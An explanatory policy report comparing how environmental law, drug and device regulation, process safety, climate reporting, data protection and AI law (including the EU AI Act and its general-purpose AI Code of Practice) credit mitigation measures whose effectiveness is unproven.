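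They raised two further objections that apply to many large programmes. First, a state must restore and protect its sites in any case, so it cannot use the benefits of that work to justify new damage. Second, an average cannot show that every site is safe. The Dutch assessment had found that grazing and manure spreading would not increase nitrogen on average, but a farm can damage a vulnerable heath beside it even while emissions fall elsewhere.

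The judges allowed programmes in which an authority assesses many projects together and exempts the small ones, provided the assessment leaves no reasonable scientific doubt about any site. They did not say that a measure must always have produced results before it counts. In principle, a planned measure to reduce a project's harm can count if its effect is certain enough, although few measures for restoring damaged ecosystems are likely to meet that standard.

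### What the rule cost

On 29 May 2019, the Raad van State, the highest Dutch administrative court, ruled that the government could not use the programme as a basis for permits. The ruling held up about 18,000 projects, including housing, roads and farm extensions, according to the most widely reported estimate. About 3,600 businesses had followed the rules as the government explained them and relied on notification, but now needed permits they did not have.

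The government then lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour in March 2020 to get reductions it could count, partly so that new homes could be built. It also exempted the construction phase of projects from nitrogen permits, arguing that a new package of measures would more than make up for the temporary emissions. In November 2022, the Raad van State rejected the exemption in a case about Porthos, a plan to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea. The government had repeated its earlier mistake by relying on the package. Industry and Energy, a trade publication, reported that the vast majority of the measures had not yet been implemented. Porthos still got its permission in August 2023, after the court accepted an assessment of the project's own effects.

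The ruling affected 18,000 projects, but that figure overstates the disruption caused by refusing credit. It combines projects that were delayed with those that were abandoned, and harmless projects with harmful ones. Some of the disruption arose because the government had given credit for four years and then had to withdraw it. If it had waited for results from the start, developers would still have faced delays, but thousands of businesses would not have invested relying on an invalid exemption.

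Even so, the rule imposed a real burden, much of it on people who had no say in the programme. A farmer or housebuilder whose project adds a few grams of nitrogen per hectare cannot prove that a national restoration plan will work. The rule gives the state a reason to carry out measures early, because it credits only results, but applicants have to wait if the state is slow.

The rule is now under political pressure. LTO (2026), the Dutch farmers' organisation, which has a stake in the outcome, notes that the European Commission's 2026 "stress test" of the EU's nature laws explicitly covers Article 6. The Commission also proposed a regulation in December 2025 to speed up environmental assessments.

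### The evidence assessors had before approval

For developers who must prove that a measure will work, the European Commission's *Assessment of plans and projects in relation to Natura 2000 sites* (2021), a guide for authorities, suggests earlier projects of the same kind as one source of evidence, especially if someone made quantitative predictions and then monitored the results. Researchers who have looked for such evidence have found little.

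*Evidence shortfalls in the recommendations and guidance underpinning ecological mitigation for infrastructure developments* (Hunter et al., 2021) examined 50 British planning applications for housing. Ecologists advising the developers had recommended 446 measures, which the researchers grouped into 65 types, such as bat boxes and newt fences. The researchers then looked up each type in Conservation Evidence, a database of studies that test conservation measures. More than half of the types had never been tested, and only 13 were rated beneficial there.

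The ecologists had justified 56% of their recommendations by citing published guidance. Hunter and colleagues followed the references in that guidance and found that fewer than 10% led to a test of a measure. Some of the guidance documents on bats, amphibians and reptiles cited each other. A reader who saw an official guide cited would probably have assumed that someone had tested the measure.

Singh and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in other countries. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, they reviewed reports from seven countries and recorded how each one got from predicted harm to a final rating. The reports rated few harms as significant. They often described mitigation as effective without a clear justification, and some of the measures were mitigation in name only. This alone does not prove that the final ratings were wrong, since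 good planning would also produce few significant harms, but readers could not tell whether the ratings reflected good planning or optimism.

### What happened after approval

Follow-up studies have found that some mitigation measures were never carried out, some were never monitored, and some failed. The studies use different samples, so their percentages cannot be combined into a single failure rate.

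Some planned mitigation is not carried out. Kiera Chapman, Malcolm Tait and colleagues visited 42 new housing developments in England for *Lost Nature* (2024), a report that the campaign group Wild Justice commissioned. They looked for the bird boxes, hedges, ponds and other features in the planning documents and found 53% of them, or 34% excluding newly planted trees. They checked only whether the features were present, so some of those they found may be of no use to wildlife.

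In an earlier example from Canada, the fisheries law of the time generally required developers who destroyed fish habitat to create new habitat to replace it. Quigley and Harper inspected 52 of these replacement projects for *Compliance with Canada's Fisheries Act* (2006). In about 86% of the authorisations, the developer had destroyed more habitat than allowed, created less than required, or both. Sixty-seven percent of the projects ended with a net loss of habitat area.

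**Carried out but not monitored.** In a separate review of government files, *No Net Loss of Fish Habitat* (2005), Harper and Quigley looked at 124 authorisations to see whether the new habitat had made up for the old. They could tell for only 17, so an official could not report the other 107 as either successes or failures. Many developers had not done the monitoring their permits required, and many others had recorded general impressions instead of measurements.

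For *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss* (2006), Quigley and Harper then measured the results themselves at 16 Canadian sites, comparing the amount of fish, invertebrates, algae and bankside vegetation in new and reference habitats. About 63% of the projects produced a net loss of productivity, 25% produced no net change and 12% produced a gain. With so few sites, the true share of projects with a net loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

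The widest review is by zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019), *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*. A biodiversity offset is habitat that a developer creates, restores or protects to make up for damage elsewhere. The reviewers found only 32 reports of observed ecological outcomes among 15,715 articles, covering more than 300,000 hectares of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets reported no net loss. Most of these were in wetlands, and most of the studies measured success by area, which is a poor measure of how well a habitat functions. None of the four forest studies found success, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests.

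These results support the judges' scepticism in *Briels* about habitat that does not yet exist. They are much less relevant to measures that stop harm at its source, such as a silt trap on a building site, because an engineer can often test these in days. A single discount for all environmental mitigation would therefore be too small for some measures and too large for others.

Both the global review and the Canadian measurements suggest that a margin for error helps. zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that the most common explanation for an offset's success was that it covered a much larger area than the one destroyed. At the Canadian sites with a net gain, developers had created an average of 4.8 square metres for each square metre lost, compared with 0.7 at the sites with a net loss. Extra area can make up for new habitat that works only half as well as the original, but not for habitat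 that doesn't work at all.

### Canada's follow-up programmes

Canadian federal law treats uncertainty differently, allowing the government to approve a project but requiring the developer to find out what happens. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 defines a follow-up programme as one that verifies the accuracy of the impact assessment and determines the effectiveness of any mitigation measures. Earlier Canadian assessment law used almost the same definition. When the government approves a project under the Act, it must require a follow-up programme as a condition. It may also require an adaptive management plan, which sets out how the developer will respond to the results.

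The Act has separate checks for the predicted harm and the mitigation because an error in the prediction can hide a failure of the mitigation. Suppose an assessor predicts that a dam will reduce a salmon run by 40% without a fish ladder and that the ladder will halve the loss to 20%. Ten years later, the run is down by 20%. This matches the prediction, but the result would be the same if the dam did only half the predicted harm and the ladder did nothing. The next assessor could then cite the dam as evidence that ladders work, even if this one didn't. To tell these cases apart, biologists could tag salmon below the dam and count how many pass through the ladder.

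The permit conditions usually require the developer to monitor the effect, compare it with the prediction and decide whether the measures are sufficient. If they are not, the developer must change or add measures and then monitor those as well. This goes well beyond the compliance monitoring that Californian law requires.

One weakness of follow-up is that the developer usually does the monitoring and has little reason to look hard for poor results. The fisheries permits, though a separate system, show that a legal duty to monitor does not guarantee useful data. A programme also needs to state what result triggers action, because otherwise the parties can argue about whether a disappointing figure is bad enough to require it.

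The two systems disagree mainly about what an authority may do before the results arrive. The Dutch nitrogen programme had monitoring and adjustment, and Germany planned to monitor its fish ladder, yet the CJEU gave neither any credit for this. In Canada, a planned measure can support approval as long as somebody will check it. The Canadian approach is reasonable if the harm appears slowly, the monitoring can detect it in time and the developer can still repair the damage or stop. The River Nore meets none of these conditions. It has perhaps 300 adult mussels left and no young, so a survey that found a failed silt barrier might come too late to save them.

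## How medicine, process safety and climate reporting mark unproven measures

European and Canadian environmental law determines what an authority may approve when nobody yet knows whether a measure works. Doctors, chemical engineers and climate officials also often lack evidence that a measure works. Since the 1990s they have developed standard ways to show readers that this evidence is missing: a warning on a product's label, a test that safeguards must pass to be counted in a risk calculation, and a separate line in an emissions forecast.

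### The humanitarian device label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects the maker of a high-risk medical device to give reasonable assurance that it is effective. A rare disease may have too few patients to show this. An exemption dating from the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 lets makers sell devices for conditions that affect at most 8,000 people a year in the United States. *Orphan medical devices*, a comparison of American and European rules, explains that makers using the exemption need to show only a "probable benefit".

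In return, the eCFR's *Original applications*, section 814.104 of the US government's online regulations, requires the label to name the disease for which federal law authorises the device and then include this statement: "The effectiveness of this device for this use has not been demonstrated." This is plainer than the Californian label "significant and unavoidable", which describes the harm but not why the agency chose that label, so readers have to look up the reason.

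In addition to the warning, an ethics board generally has to approve use of the device at each clinic. If the device is priced above $250, an accountant or a responsible person at the company must verify that the price does not exceed the cost of developing, making and distributing it. However, section 814.104 sets no deadline for the maker to find out whether the device works.

The history of Wingspan, a stent that holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, shows why that matters. The FDA approved it under the exemption in 2005 on the basis of one study of 45 patients with no comparison group. According to a blog post from the medical journal NEJM, researchers later randomly assigned 451 patients to intensive medical treatment alone or with the stent. They stopped the trial early because strokes and deaths were much more common in the stent group.

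In March 2012, advisers to the FDA agreed there was no evidence that the stent was better than the medical treatment for most patients with this condition. That August the agency approved a revised indication (approved use) and new warnings. In a letter, it told a petitioner that the trial was not a basis for withdrawing the approval. It also ordered a follow-up study. In *Use of Stryker Wingspan Stent System Outside Approved Indications*, the FDA reported significantly more strokes and deaths within 72 hours when doctors used the stent outside its approved indication.

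The label had always been accurate, but "has not been demonstrated" can describe a device that probably helps, one that does nothing or one that injures people. A patient in 2008 had no way to tell which of these Wingspan was.

### The accelerated approval label

The FDA has had a similar arrangement for drugs since 1992, called *accelerated approval*. It can approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. But here the maker must then run a *confirmatory trial* to check that patients do feel better, function better or live longer.

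The FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) contains model wording for these labels. The label should name the surrogate, such as tumour response rate, and, where necessary, the benefits not yet established, such as longer survival. It should also say that the drug may keep its approval for that use only if a confirmatory trial verifies the benefit. Once a trial verifies the benefit, the maker should remove or revise the caution. The FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails, if the maker does not pursue it diligently, or if other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective.

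Regulations require the label to describe the uncertainty, but the model wording is only a recommendation. *Researchers call on FDA to get tough on accelerated approval labeling* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports on a review of 110 drug uses still awaiting full approval. Twelve labels mentioned neither accelerated approval nor the surrogate, and none gave the outcomes the confirmatory trials were measuring. PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, replied that the FDA could not enforce non-binding guidance and that most of the approvals in the review predated the guidance.

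### Late trials and missing benefits

The caution on an accelerated-approval drug's label is temporary only if the confirmatory trial is completed. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined 177 trial requirements for 140 indications approved between January 2012 and July 2021. The FDA had allowed a median of 3.5 years to complete the trials. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of these were late. Among trials for conditions other than cancer, 15 of 16 were late.

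The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) identified four drug applications with confirmatory trials between five and nearly twelve years behind schedule (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late (*The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*). They do not say how many trials were on time, so their count cannot show whether punctuality has improved.

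*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large study of results, followed 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, makers or the agency had withdrawn 16, and 23 still had trials under way. Patients lived longer on the drug in 27 of the 90 indications and did not in 30, while the effect on survival in the other 33 was not yet known.

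Conversion to regular approval was weak evidence that a drug extended life. Of the 51 converted indications, 26 had no evidence of a survival benefit. The FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints again for the conversion, so the caution could come off the label before anyone knew whether the drug extended life.

Survival is a strict test because a drug can improve a patient's life without lengthening it, and because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which hides some of its effect. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) also counted improvements in quality of life. Even so, it found a demonstrated benefit in only 20 of the 46 indications with more than five years of follow-up, although the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Cliff told AACR, in *Accelerated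 Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

Refusing early access to all these drugs would also have shortened some patients' lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, about 76,000 additional years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, and nearly half of the 179,000 patients received drugs for uses with no survival benefit. Patients could not have known from the label alone whether a drug would turn out to extend survival.

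Congress strengthened enforcement in 2022. The FDA can now require a maker to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, makers must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports 25 withdrawn cancer indications since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. Makers have contested a withdrawal only three times. The dispute over Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30 months under the old procedure, while the dispute over the cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months under the new one.

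The FDA can still decline to act on a failed trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children. In the confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA nevertheless gave the therapy full approval for patients who could walk, because some secondary measures had improved, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. Several patients later died of liver failure.

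### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have a stricter rule for their own calculations. A safeguard that has not earned credit stays out of the arithmetic altogether.

Companies developed *layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA, in the 1990s to estimate how often a particular accident would happen at a plant. The standard text is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The analyst estimates how many times a year an *initiating event*, such as a failed gauge, occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed. A failure probability of 0.1 is the same as an effectiveness of 90% in the residual risk formula.

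A safeguard counts as a layer only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Effective.** It can prevent the accident on its own when it works as designed.
- **Independent.** Neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer can disable it.
- **Auditable.** Someone can check through records, inspection or testing that it performs as claimed.

Training, written procedures and warning signs do not normally qualify. They may well prevent accidents, but an analyst cannot assume that a sign will stop nine overflows in ten. The centre's worksheet lists such safeguards in a separate row, so a reader can see that the company has them and that they have not lowered the result.

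Suppose that a pump is filling a tank with petrol and that the level gauge fails once every ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. The company claims two layers. One is an alarm that warns an operator to stop the pump, and the other is a switch that shuts the pump off automatically. Each has a failure probability of 0.1. With both credited, the tank overflows this often:

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years**

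An auditor then finds that the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge. If the gauge sticks, the alarm stays silent, so it offers no protection in this scenario and the analyst must disallow it:

**0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years**

The plant hasn't changed, but now that the analyst knows how the alarm works, the estimated chance of an overflow over a 30-year working life rises from about 3% to about 26%. If the company's limit is 0.001 overflows a year, it has to add a layer of protection or give the alarm its own sensor.

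Both kinds of fault occurred at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, in December 2005, as British safety regulators described in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011). The gauge on a petrol tank stuck during filling, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the supply, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who ran the site did not understand this, and nobody had fitted one. The tank overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

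The switch was independent on paper, and staff had tested it, although the test could leave it disabled. LOPA requires that a layer can be audited, but the calculation cannot guarantee that anyone audits it properly. Analysts also often take failure probabilities from industry tables, so a figure of 0.1 may describe similar equipment elsewhere rather than the switch on the tank.

Enforcement depends mainly on company rules and auditors. Since 1992, US safety regulations have required hazardous plants to analyse their process hazards and to update the analysis at least every five years, but they do not prescribe layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A company that credits too many layers may not discover the mistake until an inspector reads the worksheet or a tank overflows.

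### Climate projections with and without planned policies

A government can make its greenhouse gas emissions forecast look better by including laws it has not passed. The UN climate convention's 1999 reporting guidelines for industrialised countries prevent this by separating forecasts that include such laws from those that do not.

| Projection | Policies it includes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Without measures | None introduced after a chosen starting year | Optional |
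| With measures | Those in operation or officially adopted | Required |
| With additional measures | The same, plus planned policies | Optional |

A policy is *adopted* once the government has made an official decision and clearly committed to carrying it out. It is *planned* if it is under discussion and has a realistic chance of adoption.

A country might aim to cut its emissions to 65 million tonnes by 2030. Its existing and adopted policies would bring them down to 80 million, and ministers expect a proposed carbon tax to remove the other 15 million. The country must report 80 million as its projection "with measures". It may also report 65 million, but only as a projection "with additional measures", so that readers can see the target depends on a tax that does not yet exist. The Dutch nitrogen programme credited future improvements without separating them in this way.

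Governments agreed the reporting rules under the Paris Agreement in 2018. The rules keep the same headings, but developing countries that need flexibility are only encouraged to report projections. Teams of international experts review the reports and can recommend corrections. The review is explicitly non-punitive, so a country whose forecast is too optimistic faces little consequence beyond embarrassment.

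The dividing line is also political. It depends on whether a government has committed to a policy, and the policy's effect may be just as uncertain after that commitment as before. A subsidy with ten years of results and a regulation adopted last week each lower the main figure by the amount the government's modellers expect. A measure that is required but not yet in operation counts in full, although an environmental assessor would still call it planned.

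Adopted policies can also be blocked. The US Environmental Protection Agency completed the Clean Power Plan, a regulation to cut emissions from power stations, in August 2015. The Supreme Court suspended it six months later, and it never took effect. The UN definitions would have allowed a forecaster in autumn 2015 to put the plan's whole expected reduction under "with measures".

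## What data protection and AI law require for planned and unproven measures

Laws on personal data and artificial intelligence require organisations to write down a risk and the measures against it, usually before a system is in use, when few of the measures have a track record. The laws differ on whether an unproven measure may lower the reported risk, and the organisation that wants to go ahead often decides this itself. Most of these laws are less exact than climate reporting rules, which keep planned policies out of a country's main forecast, or chemical engineering practice, in which engineers leave a doubtful alarm out of the risk calculation.

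### European data protection assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a *data protection impact assessment* before any use of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. For example, a hospital that processes its patients' genetic and health records needs one. The organisation responsible for the data, which the law calls the *controller*, must make sure someone carries out the assessment.

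Article 35 requires the assessment to include the measures "envisaged" to address the risks, so planned measures belong in it. The article does not require evidence that they work. Such evidence is hard to get because the assessment must come before the processing. WP29, the group of national regulators that interpreted EU data protection law until 2018, advised controllers to start the assessment as early in the design as they could and to keep revising it. It added that controllers cannot postpone the assessment because it might need updating later.

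Planned measures do not count when a controller decides whether it needs an assessment. WP29 listed nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large-scale processing and vulnerable people, and considered two enough to require an assessment in most cases. The more signs a project shows, the more likely it is to need one, "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". The CJEU took the same approach in habitats law when it told authorities to ignore protective measures at screening.

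The rule on consulting the regulator is harder to interpret. Article 36, as reproduced in Algolia's *Article 36. Prior consultation*, requires controllers to consult the regulator if the assessment shows that the risk to people would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this refers to the risk before mitigation, so almost every assessment would go to the regulator, since controllers only have to write one when a high risk is likely.

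The regulators read the legal wording differently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission repeats it in *Prior Consultation*, then explains that, in practice, controllers must consult the regulator when high risks remain after safeguards. The Greek authority, HDPA, likewise refers to a high risk that the controller cannot adequately mitigate, and wants each request to describe the residual high risks in detail. The GDPR's preamble supports this reading, describing consultation as necessary when the controller believes it cannot mitigate the risk by reasonable means.

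This reading saves regulators a lot of paperwork, but it means that whether anyone outside sees the assessment depends on how effective the controller assumes its own measures are. Suppose the hospital wants to share patient records with a research company after removing names and other identifying details. Without that step, the risk is clearly high. If the hospital assumes the planned method will work fully, it can rate the residual risk as low and start without telling the regulator, avoiding the review most likely to question that assumption. If it assumes no benefit until somebody has tried to re-identify patients from a sample, the risk stays high and it must consult the regulator. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it can forbid the processing.

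The hospital takes some legal risk by doing this. A regulator that investigates later can fine a controller up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to consult. Article 32 also calls for regular testing of how well security measures work, where appropriate. But the hospital can rate the risk before it has the results, and Article 32 covers only security, so it does not apply to a measure against unfair decisions, for instance.

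### The 2026 template

In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced WP29, adopted a draft form that would make this kind of optimism easier to spot. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has one column for whether measures are appropriate and effective and another for whether they are planned, partially implemented or implemented. Readers can therefore see if a low rating depends on a measure that does not exist yet.

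The status column has no option beyond "implemented", so an untested measure gets the same status as one with ten years of good results. The form shows the difference only if the controller explains it in the discussion column, and it sets no standard of evidence for that explanation.

One table in the form also resembles Caltrans's treatment of the redwoods, because it lists the threats posed by the processing as designed, with the mitigation measures already included. A later step rates the "inherent" risk, but a controller who copies the threats from that table may rate them with the measures counted in. Readers would then not learn how serious the harm would be if the measures failed.

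The last part of the form covers residual risk. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, controllers reassess the risk after mitigation and record one of four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, rejection or referral to the regulator. Conditional approval suits an untested measure well. The hospital could allow a trial with 200 records and withhold the rest until a re-identification attempt had failed.

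*EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, adds that the controller must name the team responsible for any extra measures and give timelines and monitoring arrangements. It also reports that a risk may be unacceptable because the harm would be very severe, even if it is unlikely. This limits the value of most unproven measures, which are meant to make a harm less likely, not less severe.

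Organisations do not have to use the template. EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* set a consultation period ending on 9 June 2026. National regulators were then to start adopting the template, either as their only standard or as a model for their own.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal government quantifies the credit it gives for safety measures. Under a 2019 directive, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. The assessment is a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels, from little impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). Departments must take more precautions at higher levels.

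Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. Sixty-five questions about risk produce a *raw impact score* of up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation produce a separate score of up to 77. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, it has no effect. At 80% or above, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

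| Level | Score |
|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% |
| II | 26% to 50% |
| III | 51% to 75% |
| IV | 76% to 100% |

Suppose a department wants software to help decide who receives a disability benefit, and its raw score is 55%, or about 93 points. That is Level III. It then earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% mark, and takes the deduction:

**55% × 0.85 = 46.75%**

The system is now Level II, although nobody has tested any of the measures. The same deduction would move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II. With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

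*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the mitigation questions, which are mostly about whether a process exists. Departments answer, mostly with yes or no, whether they have a documented process for testing data for bias, whether they log the times officials overrule the software, and whether people can challenge a decision. A department can truthfully answer yes even if its bias test misses most of the bias or no appeal has ever succeeded. A few questions include a box for details, such as the metrics used to test for discrimination, but a poor result there does not change the answer to no.

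The questionnaire distinguishes planned measures from existing ones. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. Most of the mitigation questions are first about what the department will do or what the system will include, and then about what is already in place. A department can therefore earn credit for a promised measure the first time, but generally must have fulfilled the promise by the second. Some questions are in the future tense both times, such as whether the department will remove identifying details from personal information.

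In the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in early 2024, a Level III system needed the approval of the department's most senior official, and a human had to make the final decision in each case. Neither rule applied at Level II. In the benefits example, the department could therefore have answered yes to questions about untested processes and then removed the human decision-maker, who may have been the applicants' best protection.

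The guidance on missing information makes the score even more likely to understate risk. Under it, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for a mitigation question, because the department gets no points for a measure it is unsure about. But on a risk question the lowest score means the lowest risk, so a department that has no idea how serious a wrong decision would be can record "little to no impact".

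The scoring system also has strengths. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, however many points the department claims. The precautions required at each level do not reduce the score, so a department cannot use them to lower the level that made them compulsory. The results are public. In one assessment, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing claims has a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, so anyone can see that the department took no deduction. For the benefits software, readers would see both 93 and 79 points and could ask what evidence supported the difference, a question that is not on the questionnaire.

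### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring evidence. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks and adopt measures against them, starting with design changes that remove or reduce the risks as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

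The provider must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. This prevents it from choosing a pass mark to fit the results. For example, if a company decides that its recruitment software may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants in any group, and the tests show 6%, it cannot pass the system by raising the limit to 7%.

These tests cover the whole system, so a good result does not show which measure produced it. Suppose the recruitment software passes with a bias filter installed. The filter may have prevented errors, or the software may have made few errors even without it. The company would have to repeat the test with the filter switched off to find out, and Article 9 does not clearly require that. The answer may not matter to an applicant unless the company later installs the same filter in a worse system and cites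 the first result as proof that the filter works.

The provider also decides what "acceptable" means. The AI Act sets no numerical threshold, and for most types of high-risk system the provider checks its own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

Article 27 covers some of the organisations that use these systems, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders and insurers. Before first use, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The article does not require them to rate the residual risk or to show that the oversight works. A council could write that a caseworker will review every decision, without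 checking whether caseworkers ever disagree with the software.

These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the GDPR assessment remains the main EU requirement for many of these systems.

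### The Code of Practice for advanced AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

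CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. The chapter also has the most detailed rules on unproven safeguards of any law or code covered here.

### The safety margin

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) leaves developers to define which risks they will accept. A developer must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

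Measure 4.1 adds a *safety margin*, an allowance for error between the estimated risk and the highest risk judged acceptable. The margin must reflect uncertainty about the source of the risk, because a model may become more capable after the assessment; about the assessment, because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities; and about the effectiveness of the safeguards, because people may get around them or switch them off.

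Take the figures from the earlier example of a safety system: a 1% annual risk without safeguards, 0.1% with the claimed 90% effectiveness, and a limit of 0.2%. Whether a model with these figures passes depends on the margin:

| Safety margin | Highest estimate that passes | Effectiveness needed | Result with a claimed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 80% | Passes |
| Half the limit | 0.1% | 90% | Just passes |
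| Three quarters of the limit | 0.05% | 95% | Fails |

The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. A developer with weak evidence could halve the limit and report that it had allowed for uncertainty. The code also accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, and it's unclear what a margin on "moderate" would be. One sensible method would be to treat the model as if it had reached the next tier up.

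A margin also works only for safeguards that have some effect. If the safeguards in the example do nothing, the risk is 1%, however far below the limit the developer's estimate was. Extra land in a biodiversity offset has the same weakness. If a safeguard might fail completely, the developer would do better to count no risk reduction from it until there are test results.

### Deciding whether to proceed

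Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must act before continuing. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment.

This order of steps largely prevents a developer from relying on safeguards it has only planned. A company that finds the risk too high cannot release the model on a promise to add a filter by the spring. It must install the filter and assess the risk again before release. The CJEU insisted on much the same order for the Dutch nitrogen programme. The major difference is that a public authority has to be convinced that a habitat is safe, while an AI developer applies criteria it wrote itself.

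Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. The release method can determine whether a safeguard works. A filter on the company's own servers screens every reply, but if the company lets people download the model, anyone can run it without the filter. The filter's test results are then no longer evidence about the risk.

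A developer therefore needs some evidence that its safeguards withstand attack, but the code does not specify a pass rate or a minimum number of attempts. A filter that blocks 29 attacks in a row could still fail on almost one attempt in ten, as the arithmetic for clean trials shows. The developer could call that sufficiently robust, and a regulator who disagreed would have to contest the meaning of "sufficiently".

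### What the model report contains

Before putting a model on the market, the developer must write a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins used, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the filter, one such condition might be that someone publishes a way to get past it.

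Measure 7.3 separates existing safeguards from future ones. One part of the report describes every safeguard the developer has implemented, explaining how each is robust enough and what its limitations are. Another describes the developer's plans for the next six months and the new safeguards it intends to introduce for the versions and more advanced models it expects to develop. This separation should stop readers from mistaking a plan for a working safeguard, and it resembles the distinction between climate projections "with measures" and "with additional measures".

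The developer also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. If it does this well, the AI Office can see roughly how much risk reduction the developer attributes to its safeguards. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder to show only the attacks that failed, although five examples will rarely reveal an uncommon fault.

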